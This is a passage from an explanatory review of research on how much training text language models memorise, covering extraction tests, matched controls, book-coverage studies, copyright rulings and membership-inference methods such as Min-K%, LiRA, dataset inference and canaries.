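The threshold in this study is very permissive. At that probability, an attacker would need about six million tries for an even chance of success, and some of the suffixes may be predictable without having been memorized. Even so, in Llama 3 8B, only 318 of the 50,000 suffixes passed under any condition after 32-token prefixes, and 858 after 128-token prefixes. Wrapping the prompt in the model's chat format, which calls for an answer instead of a continuation, substantially lowered the measured rates.

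### Models that fill gaps

The attacks above all rely on a model that writes from left to right. Some models learn to fill in missing words instead, and early results suggested that they leak less. Carlini and colleagues tested Google's T5, which learns to restore randomly deleted words. A version with 3 billion parameters restored all the missing words in 3.5% of passages with 100 copies in its training data, whereas a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 53.6% of such passages in the prefix test. This is only a rough comparison because the training data and tests differed.

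Diffusion language models have revived the idea for general text generation. They start with hidden tokens and reveal them step by step, in any order, using the text on both sides. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapted the repeated-tries measure to these models. It found that, when prompted with ordinary prefixes, they leaked less personal information than left-to-right models of similar size.

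A prefix may be the wrong prompt for extracting training text from a diffusion language model. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) gave two such models 50 tokens of each 100-token passage and varied which 50 they revealed. LLaDA-8B restored the rest exactly in 0.18% of cases when given the first 50 tokens, and in 0.41% when given 25 tokens at each end. For Dream-7B, the rates were 0.04% and 0.14%.

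When the 50 revealed tokens were scattered at random, LLaDA restored 56% of the hidden tokens but only 0.37% of whole passages. Most of the tokens it got right were easy to guess from their neighbours, so a high share of correct tokens is poor evidence of extraction.

These rates come from a small experiment. The developers of LLaDA and Dream have not released their original training data, so Wang and Asokan trained the models for five more passes over 10,000 passages and tried to extract those. The results show that the position of the known text affects extraction, but not how much of the original training data could be extracted from either model.

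Filling gaps also lets an attacker recover a training question from its answer. The researchers trained the models on 10,000 question-answer pairs, then supplied only the answers. LLaDA restored 3.4% of the questions exactly and Dream 1.8%, compared with about 10% of the answers when the researchers supplied the questions. The recovered questions all came from the training data, so the experiment does not show that someone could reconstruct a new question from a chatbot's reply. The risk is to people whose conversations a developer has used for training, if someone else has the chatbot's replies.

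## Telling memorised text from predictable text

Most of the extraction rates in the previous section count a success whenever a model reproduces a training passage, but two papers from 2025 question whether this is evidence of memorisation. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted passages from the training data, trained new models from scratch, and found that the new models could still complete many of the deleted passages word for word. Morris and colleagues (2025) add that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string. Using only a passage's true opening as the prompt doesn't fully solve this, because the model may be able to predict the rest. Reproduction alone therefore doesn't prove that a model has memorised a passage.

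Cooper and colleagues agree that reproducing a passage is not enough to show memorisation, but they argue that extraction can still be reliable evidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, they propose running the same extraction procedure on similar text that the model cannot have seen, and claiming memorisation only for passages that score above this baseline.

### Passages that survive deletion

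Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded which documents it continued correctly for another 25. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages and trained new models on what remained. These models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers also deleted text that overlapped only partly with the passages, the figure fell to about 1%.

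This drop suggests that most of the 40% came from text the exact deletion missed. Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments in the remaining data, and some passages followed a simple pattern such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the set-up with a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. Licences often exist in many slightly different versions, so deleting one version leaves the others.

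In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model to recite a chosen text without including any long stretch of it in the training data. One method was to cut the text into overlapping fragments, each too short for a standard search to count as a match. Only someone who has the whole text can prepare such fragments, so its content does reach the model. But the developer could truthfully say that the text was not in the training data by the usual definition.

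Cooper and colleagues respond that near-duplicates count as training data, and that neither Liu and colleagues nor Morris and colleagues removed them from the text they treated as unseen. Liu and colleagues also name near-duplicates as an explanation, so the two sides disagree mainly about how to describe what happened. The experiments are good evidence that searching for exact matches is a poor way to decide what a model was trained on, but much weaker evidence that models reproduce long, distinctive passages that appeared in no form in their training data.

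### Prompts shorter than the text

Steering is a separate problem. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, tried to solve it by taking the length of the prompt into account. Their measure is

compression ratio = tokens in the target text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

One test divides the length of a training text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it, and counts the text as memorised if the ratio is above 1. A prompt as long as the text could contain the text itself, but if a shorter one works, the model must supply some of the information. A search program adjusts the tokens of the prompt until the model outputs the text, then tries again with a shorter prompt. The resulting prompts are often gibberish. Because the program may miss the shortest prompt, the true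 ratio may be higher than measured.

This measure can detect stored text that the prefix test misses. The researchers trained the language model Phi-1.5 on questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of the answers. After 16 steps of this second round of training, the model could no longer complete any of those answers, but short prompts could still make it produce a considerable share of them.

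As a check, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the search on 100 strings of random tokens and on news sentences written after the Pythia models were trained. They never found a prompt shorter than its target. With Pythia 1.4B, they found a shorter prompt for almost half of the famous quotations they tested. They acknowledge that their measure does not handle algorithmic text well, since a short instruction to count to 1,000 produces a very long output.

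Cooper and colleagues object that random strings and news sentences are poor controls for famous quotations, and that the checks used only Pythia models although some of the main results came from other models. They ran the search on Llama 2 13B with a well-known line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky about missed shots, and found a 14-token prompt that produced its 17 tokens. They then tried a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. A 22-token prompt produced its 23 tokens, so this measure wrongly classifies the remark as memorised.

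This counterexample has weaknesses. The prompt contained several words from Brunson's remark, and the ratio was only 1.05. Cooper and colleagues also relaxed the definition of success, accepting an average probability of at least 0.9 per token rather than requiring greedy decoding to produce the text. At that threshold, the model might produce the whole remark only about 9% of the time. The example still shows that a ratio slightly above 1 does not prove memorisation, but it is less of a problem for much higher ratios.

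### A comparison with unseen text

The matched comparison works with any kind of prompt, as long as the investigator treats both groups of text in the same way:

1. Fix the procedure in advance, including the model, the prompts, the decoding rule and the score. The score is usually the probability that the model generates the passage after its true opening.
2. Collect controls, which are passages of the same kind and length that the model cannot have seen. If the passages under test come from old Wikipedia articles, the controls could come from articles written after training ended.
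3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.
4. Score the controls and rank them. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score.
5. Score each passage under test, and claim memorisation only if its score is above the threshold.

Statisticians call this a conformal test. It is equivalent to calculating, for each passage,

p = (1 + c) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of controls and c is the number that score at least as high as the passage. The investigator claims memorisation if p is no greater than the chosen rate. With 5,000 controls, a passage that four controls match or beat has a p of 5/5,001, just under 0.1%, and passes. If five controls match or beat it, p is about 0.12% and it fails.

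If the model has never seen the passage, and the passage resembles the controls in everything that affects the score, it is equally likely to land at any of the 5,001 ranks. Its chance of landing in the top five is therefore 5 in 5,001, however the scores are distributed.

The comparison also accounts for steering, because a prompt that gives away the answer, or pushes the model towards it, raises the controls' scores and therefore the threshold. The chat model described earlier, which repeated passages from its prompt, succeeded with about 70% of training and unseen passages alike, so the conformal test would not identify any of them as memorised.

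A passage that fails the test may still be memorised. The false-positive rate applies to each passage separately, so an investigator who tests 5,000 passages the model has never seen, at a rate of 0.1%, should expect about five false claims of memorisation. Someone searching a large archive for a few memorised documents therefore needs a much lower rate, and many more controls to support it.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the fragment experiment of Liu and colleagues, because deliberately building training data around one text makes that text unlike any control. The test would probably classify the text as memorised, which seems right, but it would be wrong to conclude that the data contained a near-copy of the whole text.

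### Ten tokens and fifty

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage, and it continued the text with greedy decoding.

| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor |
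|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor is the false-positive rate that the controls can guarantee, which is slightly higher than the share of controls the model reproduced. With 10 tokens, the floor is about a quarter of the 7.54% rate for training passages. Without controls, all 7.54% would have counted as memorised. With 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one control, which contained older text that was probably in the training data.

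This is a serious problem for studies that count short matches. Cooper and colleagues criticise *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of copyrighted books, for counting every matching run of five or more words as evidence of extraction. Such runs can be evidence when taken together, but only if the study also measures how many occur for books the model was not trained on.

Cooper and colleagues also calculated the exact probability of each continuation when sampling from the 40 most likely tokens. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the probability threshold for counting a 10-token continuation as memorised was 0.95, because many unseen continuations of that length are almost certain. For 50 tokens, the threshold was about 9 in a million. Longer passages are harder to reproduce but easier to tell apart from predictable text, so more of them counted as memorised. After the researchers subtracted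 the false-positive rate, the share of training passages was 1.06% with 10 tokens and 2.64% with 50.

The same method can separate the effect of model size on memorisation from its effect on prediction in general. In a version of the experiment that allowed every token in the vocabulary, the calibrated rates at the same target were 2.74% for the model with 7 billion parameters, 3.68% for 13 billion and 3.70% for 32 billion. At a looser false-positive rate of 1%, they were 7.62%, 9.08% and 11.38%. Larger models therefore seem to memorise more, although the experiment could not distinguish the two largest at the stricter rate.

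### Two hundred books

Average rates are of little use to an author who wants to know about one book. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest themselves, including popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors suing Meta.

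They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that the model would generate the second half of the window from the first. The overlapping windows find stored passages wherever they begin. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall in at least one continuation with a probability above a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 1%, two books gave very different results:

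| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models were trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. For most of the 200 books, the researchers could extract little or nothing from most models.

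Models of similar size also differed in how much they memorised. With a minimum probability of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of 49.1% for *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. The developers of Qwen and DeepSeek have not said whether they used Books3, so their training data may have contained fewer copies of the book. But the models in Meta's series all used Books3, and the newer ones generally memorised more than older ones of about the same size.

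A low figure can also result from a short prefix. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. To check whether a long enough prefix makes any book look memorised, the researchers repeated the test on books published in 2025, after the model's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, coverage stayed at zero, even with the longest prefixes.

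Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce text from only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These included quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably learned from other websites. Memorising a passage that appears in a book therefore does not prove that a model was trained on the book.

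### Memorised but out of reach

The 2025 study used 0.1% as its minimum because the controls stayed far below it. In the 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues calculated a separate threshold for each book. They paired four books from Books3 with later books by the same authors, published after Llama 3.1's training data ends. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the control was Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They scored every window in the control, removed passages that quoted older text, and rounded the highest remaining score up to the next power of ten.

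| Book | Threshold for Llama 3.1 70B | Share of the book above it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | Effectively none |

Only one window of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, scored above its threshold. The model was trained on this book too, but assigned its passages about the same range of probabilities as passages from a Finder novel that was not in the training data.

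If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest calling a passage extractably memorised only if it clears the threshold and an attacker could obtain it with a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries and a 95% chance of success, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, or 18.7% if up to five edits are allowed.

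The figures of 68.5% and 12.3% are compatible because a passage counts as memorised if it is more probable than unseen text of the same kind, but can be extracted only if it is probable enough to appear in the model's output. For a 50-token passage, an average probability of about 0.38 per token gives a total probability of 10⁻²¹, which no original passage in *The Secret of Secrets* exceeded. To appear within 100,000 tries, a passage of that length needs an average of about 0.81. A passage from *The Da Vinci Code* with an average of 0.6 is therefore much more probable than unseen text, but an attacker would almost never see it.

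The limit of 100,000 tries is only an illustration, and other attacks can take less computation than random sampling. The beam search described in the previous section recovered 10.4% of the book word for word, using about as much computation as 20 samples per passage. This included 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random tries would probably have missed. But both methods require the true 50 tokens before each passage, so an attacker would need much of the book to recover the rest.

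### When the controls do not match

Controls can be wrong in two ways. If they contain text from the training data, their high scores raise the threshold, and the test misses memorised passages. If they are less predictable than the passages under test, the threshold is too low, and the test labels passages as memorised when they are only predictable.

Even a few contaminated controls can have a large effect. The researchers found that 12 of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained older text, and ten of them were among the highest-scoring controls. Removing the 12 raised the measured memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate the controls allowed. The problem is worse when the control is a single book, because one famous quotation can set the threshold. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's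 "The Raven". The researchers used an AI model to search for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checked each one before removing it. Removals need this care because they can only lower the threshold, which favours a finding of memorisation.

Controls that are too unpredictable are harder to spot. The book comparison has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because its windows overlap and come from one document. Its threshold is the highest score in one other book. In the 2025 study, one passage from an unseen romance novel reached a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, well above all four thresholds in the table. That test used prefixes of 200 tokens or more, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that unseen prose can score much higher than a single control book indicates. Even with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁶, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* would count as memorised.

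Before training ended, people had also written much more about an older bestseller than about a book from 2025. The model may have learned the plot of *The Da Vinci Code* from reviews and summaries, which would make names and events easier to predict even if it had stored none of the book's sentences. If this raised the probability of each of five tokens in a passage from 0.01 to 0.9, the passage would become about six billion times more probable. *The Secret of Secrets* belongs to the same series and shares some characters, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The 68.5% figure may therefore partly reflect knowledge of the story. The 12.3% figure is much less likely to be affected, because knowing the plot is not enough to predict the exact wording of 50 tokens in a row.

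Some texts have no close control. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so an investigator would have to use other mysteries or general English prose. Cooper and colleagues accept such comparisons as long as the investigator describes the controls and limits the claim accordingly.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

The distinction between memorised and extractable text could decide copyright cases. Two European courts have reached opposite results on whether a model itself contains a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. According to Lemley and Cooper, the court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that appeared in its outputs. London's High Court ruled the same year that Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability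 AI, was not itself an infringing copy of photographs belonging to Getty Images. The courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, so the rulings do not directly contradict each other. Both came from trial-level courts, so higher courts can overturn them.

American courts have rejected the claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. According to Lemley and Cooper, courts have not yet addressed whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorised. Cooper and Grimmelmann argued in 2024 that memorised text in the weights meets the statutory definition of a copy. On that view, a copy could exist even if nobody has a practical way to extract it.

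Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will instead take a functional approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. They consider this the most likely result under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

Under a functional approach, the 68.5% figure for *The Da Vinci Code* would matter much less than the 12.3%, and even the 12.3% might not be straightforward. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is a much easier case. Cooper and colleagues generated a near-exact copy from the first few words of the opening chapter, so a person could extract the book without owning it.

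If a court found that a model's weights contain a copy of the text it memorised, the ruling would be especially serious for developers who release their weights. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B more than 100,000 times from one website in May 2025, and a court could treat each download as distributing a copy of every book the model has memorised. The developer could argue fair use, the US rule that permits some uses without the copyright owner's consent. If that failed, damages could reach $150,000 per work under US law, and a court could order the model destroyed.

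The differences between books also make it harder for authors to sue as a group. A class action requires its members to have enough in common for a court to decide their claims together. But a model may have memorised most of one author's book and nothing of another's, and the amount memorised varies even among Coates's own books. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation. If so, many authors would have to prove separately what a particular model has stored of their work.

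## Testing whether a given text was in the training data

A model may store very little of a book it was trained on, as happened with Llama 3.1 70B and *Killer Instinct*. The book's author may still want to show that the developer used it, but extraction can't help if there is nothing to extract. Membership inference looks for a much weaker effect: training on a text usually makes a model slightly better at predicting it.

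### The main scores

Membership inference is a statistical test whose null hypothesis, or starting assumption, is that the text was not in the training data. The investigator computes a score from the model's predictions and rejects this assumption if the score passes a threshold. Researchers call a text a member if it was in the training data and a non-member if it was not. A test's true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags.

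The simplest test uses raw loss as its score and flags a text if the model's average loss per token is below a cutoff. This requires only the token probabilities. But raw loss mostly measures how predictable a text is, so the test flags clichés that were not in the training data and misses unusual poems that were.

One correction, similar to the one in the attack on GPT-2, is to subtract the loss of a second model, the reference:

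score = loss in the target model − loss in the reference model

A lower score is stronger evidence of membership. A good reference model has trained on similar text but not on the text in question. Such models are hard to find because most developers collect much of the same public web. *Gap-K%* (2026) calls reference models costly and often impractical for models of this kind.

Min-K% needs no reference model. It averages the loss over only the least likely K% of a text's tokens. Suppose eight tokens in a ten-token sentence have a probability of 0.9 whether or not the model has trained on the sentence, while training on it raises the other two from 0.01 to 0.05. The average loss over all ten tokens falls by 0.32, but the average over the least likely 20% falls by 1.6. A later version, Min-K%++, also adjusts each token's score for how uncertain the model's prediction was at that position.

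The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, is among the strongest tests and by far the most expensive. The attacker trains many reference models on random selections of similar data, so that about half of them have seen the text and half have not. The attacker then fits one curve to the losses of each group and computes

Λ = p_in(target's loss) / p_out(target's loss)

where p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves. If the loss averages 2.9 in models trained with the text and 3.0 in models trained without it, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, a target loss of 2.85 is about 2.7 times as likely under the first curve. LiRA requires the target's probabilities, knowledge of how its developer trained it, a supply of similar data and enough computing power to train dozens of models.

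### Counting false accusations

Many papers summarise a test with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The AUC can be a poor guide to the harm a test can do. A test that identifies 10% of members with certainty and guesses about everything else exposes those members, yet its AUC is only 0.55. Another test may have an AUC of 0.75 because it ranks members slightly higher than non-members on average, without reliably identifying any of them.

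Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. Suppose a newspaper tests 100,000 articles, of which 1,000 were in the training data. A test with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 100 articles that were in the training data and 990 that were not, so more than 90% of the flagged articles are false positives. If the false-positive rate were 0.1% and the true-positive rate stayed at 10%, the test would flag 100 articles that were in the training data and 99 that were not, so about half would be false positives.

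### Old members and new non-members

Several early papers reported AUCs above 0.7 for large language models. The models' developers had not set aside suitable comparison text, so researchers used articles written before the end of training as members and newer articles as non-members. A test can separate these groups based on which articles discuss more recent events.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* by using the Pile, whose creators had held out a test set. They computed five scores, including raw loss, a reference model score and Min-K%, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. No AUC exceeded 0.6 except on computer code. Across the whole Pile, the largest model's AUC was 0.513 for raw loss, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for the reference score.

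When Duan and colleagues replaced the unseen Wikipedia passages with articles from August 2023 or later, the reference score's AUC for the same model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The new articles also shared fewer phrases with the training data, with about 14% of their seven-word sequences occurring somewhere in the Pile, compared with more than 30% for the original passages.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, took a standard test set, WikiMIA, and replaced its members with older Wikipedia text that Pythia had not been trained on. Min-K% still separated the old text from the new with an AUC of 0.7, even though Pythia had been trained on neither.

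In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) beat the best published results on eight test sets without querying any model. On WikiMIA, a classifier that only counted words found 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack found 43.2%. Just checking the dates mentioned in each passage found 52.3%. On a set of physics, mathematics and computing papers from arXiv, a rule that labelled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later found 10.6% of members with no false positives.

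Even papers posted a month apart differed. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", a model released that March, or a label used in submissions to a conference with a March deadline. These results remove most of the early evidence that membership tests work, though they don't show that the tests never work.

### The strong test on thousands of models

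The tests that failed on the Pile used little compute, so a stronger attack might have succeeded. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models for *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025). The models used GPT-2's design and had 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used LiRA with 128 reference models, half of them trained on any given text.

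In the most realistic experiment, each model made one pass over about 20 tokens of web text per parameter, the amount a well-known rule recommends.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. More reference models would not have helped much, since doubling their number beyond this point raised the AUC by only 0.2% in a separate test. The uneven pattern across sizes is hard to explain, though Hayes and colleagues suspect that small differences between training runs contributed to it. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently more vulnerable.

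Training texts were much easier to identify when the model had been trained on them repeatedly. For a model with 44 million parameters, the test's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the training data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. For a model with 140 million parameters, it reached 0.797 after ten passes. Developers of large models usually train for about one pass, although popular texts occur many times in the data.

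An attack with an AUC above 0.5 can also make decisions that depend on luck. The researchers trained 127 copies of the 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the order. The AUC stayed close to 0.75. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, the decisions on about 18% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with the attack giving each answer on around half of the copies. An attacker has only one copy and can't tell which decisions are this unreliable. One likely cause is that the models partly forget texts from early in training, so a text's place in the order affects its score.

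The researchers also took the 1,000 texts most vulnerable to LiRA and measured how likely the model was to continue the first 50 tokens of each with the true next 50. They found no correlation between this probability and a text's vulnerability to LiRA. A low extraction rate therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from membership inference.

### How more training data weakens the signal

Morris and colleagues, whose capacity measurements appear earlier, derived a formula that predicts when the raw-loss test will fail. They measured the test's success by its F1 score, which combines the share of members it finds with the share of its positive results that are correct. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing in their set-up. The formula is an S-shaped curve that depends on the model's capacity divided by the number of training passages.

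They tested it by training GPT-2 models on 64-token passages of web text. The table shows results for a model with 1.56 billion parameters. The middle column uses their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.

| Training passages | Capacity per passage | F1 predicted | F1 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 million | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 77 million | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 171 million | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.55 |

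A model with 124 million parameters gave similar results, though the middle prediction was nine points too high. By the same estimate, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 0.12 bits of capacity per 64 tokens of training data, less than a hundredth of the 33 bits at which the test had nearly stopped working. Morris and colleagues conclude that the loss test cannot work on the average passage for any model trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, which they say includes all contemporary language models.

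The prediction covers only this test and only the average passage, so it doesn't apply to a passage that appears a thousand times in the training data. LiRA still beat guessing at 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the loss test was close to guessing at seven. But 20 tokens per parameter is very low by current standards (Llama 3's ratio is nearly 1,900), so the models in the LiRA experiments were probably easier targets than most commercial ones.

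### A training run and its twin

The best controlled evidence from 2026 comes from an experiment using a real developer's training recipe. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last 50 billion tokens of the main training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how well the model could already predict them. They randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data and left the other out.

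The institute had released its own model from the same stage, trained on the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents. This twin is a nearly perfect reference, because it shows how the model would have behaved without them. The researchers measured the effect of membership as

effect = (gain of the inserted document) − (gain of its partner)

where the gain is the increase in average log-probability per token from the twin to the new model. For 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents inserted once, the average effect was 0.0221. That is like raising a token's probability from 0.200 to 0.2045. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is certainly real.

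The effect was too small to identify most documents. Its standard deviation between pairs (0.031) was larger than its average size. Even with the twin as the reference, the AUC was 0.767 and the test found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Dividing each score by an estimate of its random error raised the share of members found to 8.8%.

An attacker would not have the twin, so Banaei and colleagues also tried weaker references:

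| Reference | AUC |
|---|---|
| The twin | 0.767 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 |
| The published model from before this stage | 0.603 |
| None, with raw loss | 0.519 |
| None, with Min-K% | 0.527 |

The best score without a reference reached 0.566. It adjusts each token's log-probability for the expected value under the model's predictions at that position. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) proposes a related correction that combines loss with the model's uncertainty. Such corrections seem to help a little, but they don't replace a good reference.

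With a separate threshold for each source, the twin-based test identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Repetition made papers easier to identify, and the rate rose to 79% for arXiv papers inserted eight times, although this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Turning the model into a chat assistant removed little of the evidence, with 89% of the average effect remaining after the institute's full procedure.

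The new model also got better at predicting arXiv papers that were never inserted, because it had trained on many others. The average gain on these papers was 0.042, larger than the effect of membership on arXiv papers (0.023). An investigator who compared one of these unseen papers with non-members from another field would see a large difference and might wrongly attribute it to membership.

### Pooling many documents

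An author usually has more than one text, and a newspaper has thousands. If each document gives weak evidence and the errors are largely independent, averaging makes the signal stand out. With d for the average effect divided by its standard deviation, the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is roughly

(2.49 / d)²

In the OLMo experiment, d was 0.71 with the twin as the reference, which gives 12.3 pairs. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 were enough. With the older published model as the reference, d fell to 0.27 and they needed 87 pairs, which is still manageable for a newspaper. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by combining paragraph scores into scores for documents and collections. They argue that membership inference works on language models only when the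 investigator tests many documents together.

The test for a whole collection is called dataset inference. The version by Maini and colleagues works as follows:

1. The author supplies published texts that the developer may have used, and unpublished texts of the same kind, such as drafts.
2. The investigator divides each group in half and computes many membership scores for the first halves.
3. A simple linear model learns which combination of scores best separates published from unpublished text.
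4. The investigator applies this combination to the second halves and uses a standard statistical test to check whether the two groups differ.

On Pythia, the method distinguished training text from unseen text in every part of the Pile, using about 1,000 passages. It produced no false positives when both sets of text were unseen. But the researchers counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection, which is a lenient standard for an accusation.

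The method needs the model's loss, which many commercial interfaces don't reveal. Maini and colleagues imagine a trusted third party with the necessary access. Two papers try to do without the loss. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) trains the suspect model further on part of the disputed collection, then measures how much its written output shifts. The shift was larger for text in the original training data. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also relies on output alone, but can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the collection.

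All these methods depend on a fair comparison group, and adding documents doesn't correct a bad one. When Banaei and colleagues used Stack Exchange posts as the comparison group for 13 arXiv papers that were not in the training data, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

### Fine-tuned models

Membership tests are easier to carry out on fine-tuned models, which a company has trained further on a smaller collection of text, such as its customer e-mails. This is because fine-tuning often involves several passes over the data, and the original model may be publicly available for comparison. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares the two models only at the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. At other positions, both models usually give the correct token a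 high probability, so comparing them reveals little. The test runs the text through each model once and requires no training.

Having the earlier model is not enough by itself. In the OLMo experiment, it raised the AUC only to 0.603, because each document appeared once among 50 billion tokens. Fine-tuning collections are usually far smaller and more likely to contain private records, so membership inference may pose the greatest risk to individuals there.

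### Markers placed in advance

Authors can prepare a test before they publish. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, suggest adding a random number to each web page, perhaps in code that browsers don't display. The author can later use the model's loss to rank this canary against the numbers that could have been chosen instead, as in the planted-text experiments.

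If the model never saw the number, each of the possible numbers is equally likely to be the planted one. The chance that it lands in the top k is therefore at most

k / (number of possible values)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so the planted number must rank among the top 10 million to keep the false-positive rate at 1%. This rate holds however the developer trained the model, because the randomness comes from the author's choice. The author must choose at random, and the number must not affect anything else on the web. A developer can still defeat the test by removing hidden text, and a number the model sees only once may leave too weak a signal to detect.

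Watermarks spread the marker through the text itself. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and a program writes or rewrites the text to favour green ones. A model trained on enough of this text may favour them too. Zhang and colleagues report that detection can work when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. In one of their examples, a passage has 28 green tokens where ordinary writing would have about nine. The probability of this happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. The method suits some kinds of text better than others, because some writers, such as novelists, may not want a program to choose their words.

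### Whether a membership test can count as proof

Zhang and colleagues argue that, without such a marker, no membership score can prove that a developer trained a commercial model on a particular text. An accuser has to show that the score would be very unlikely if the text had been left out, which requires knowing how the model would have behaved after the same training without it. Outsiders usually don't know the rest of the training data, and couldn't afford to repeat the training if they did.

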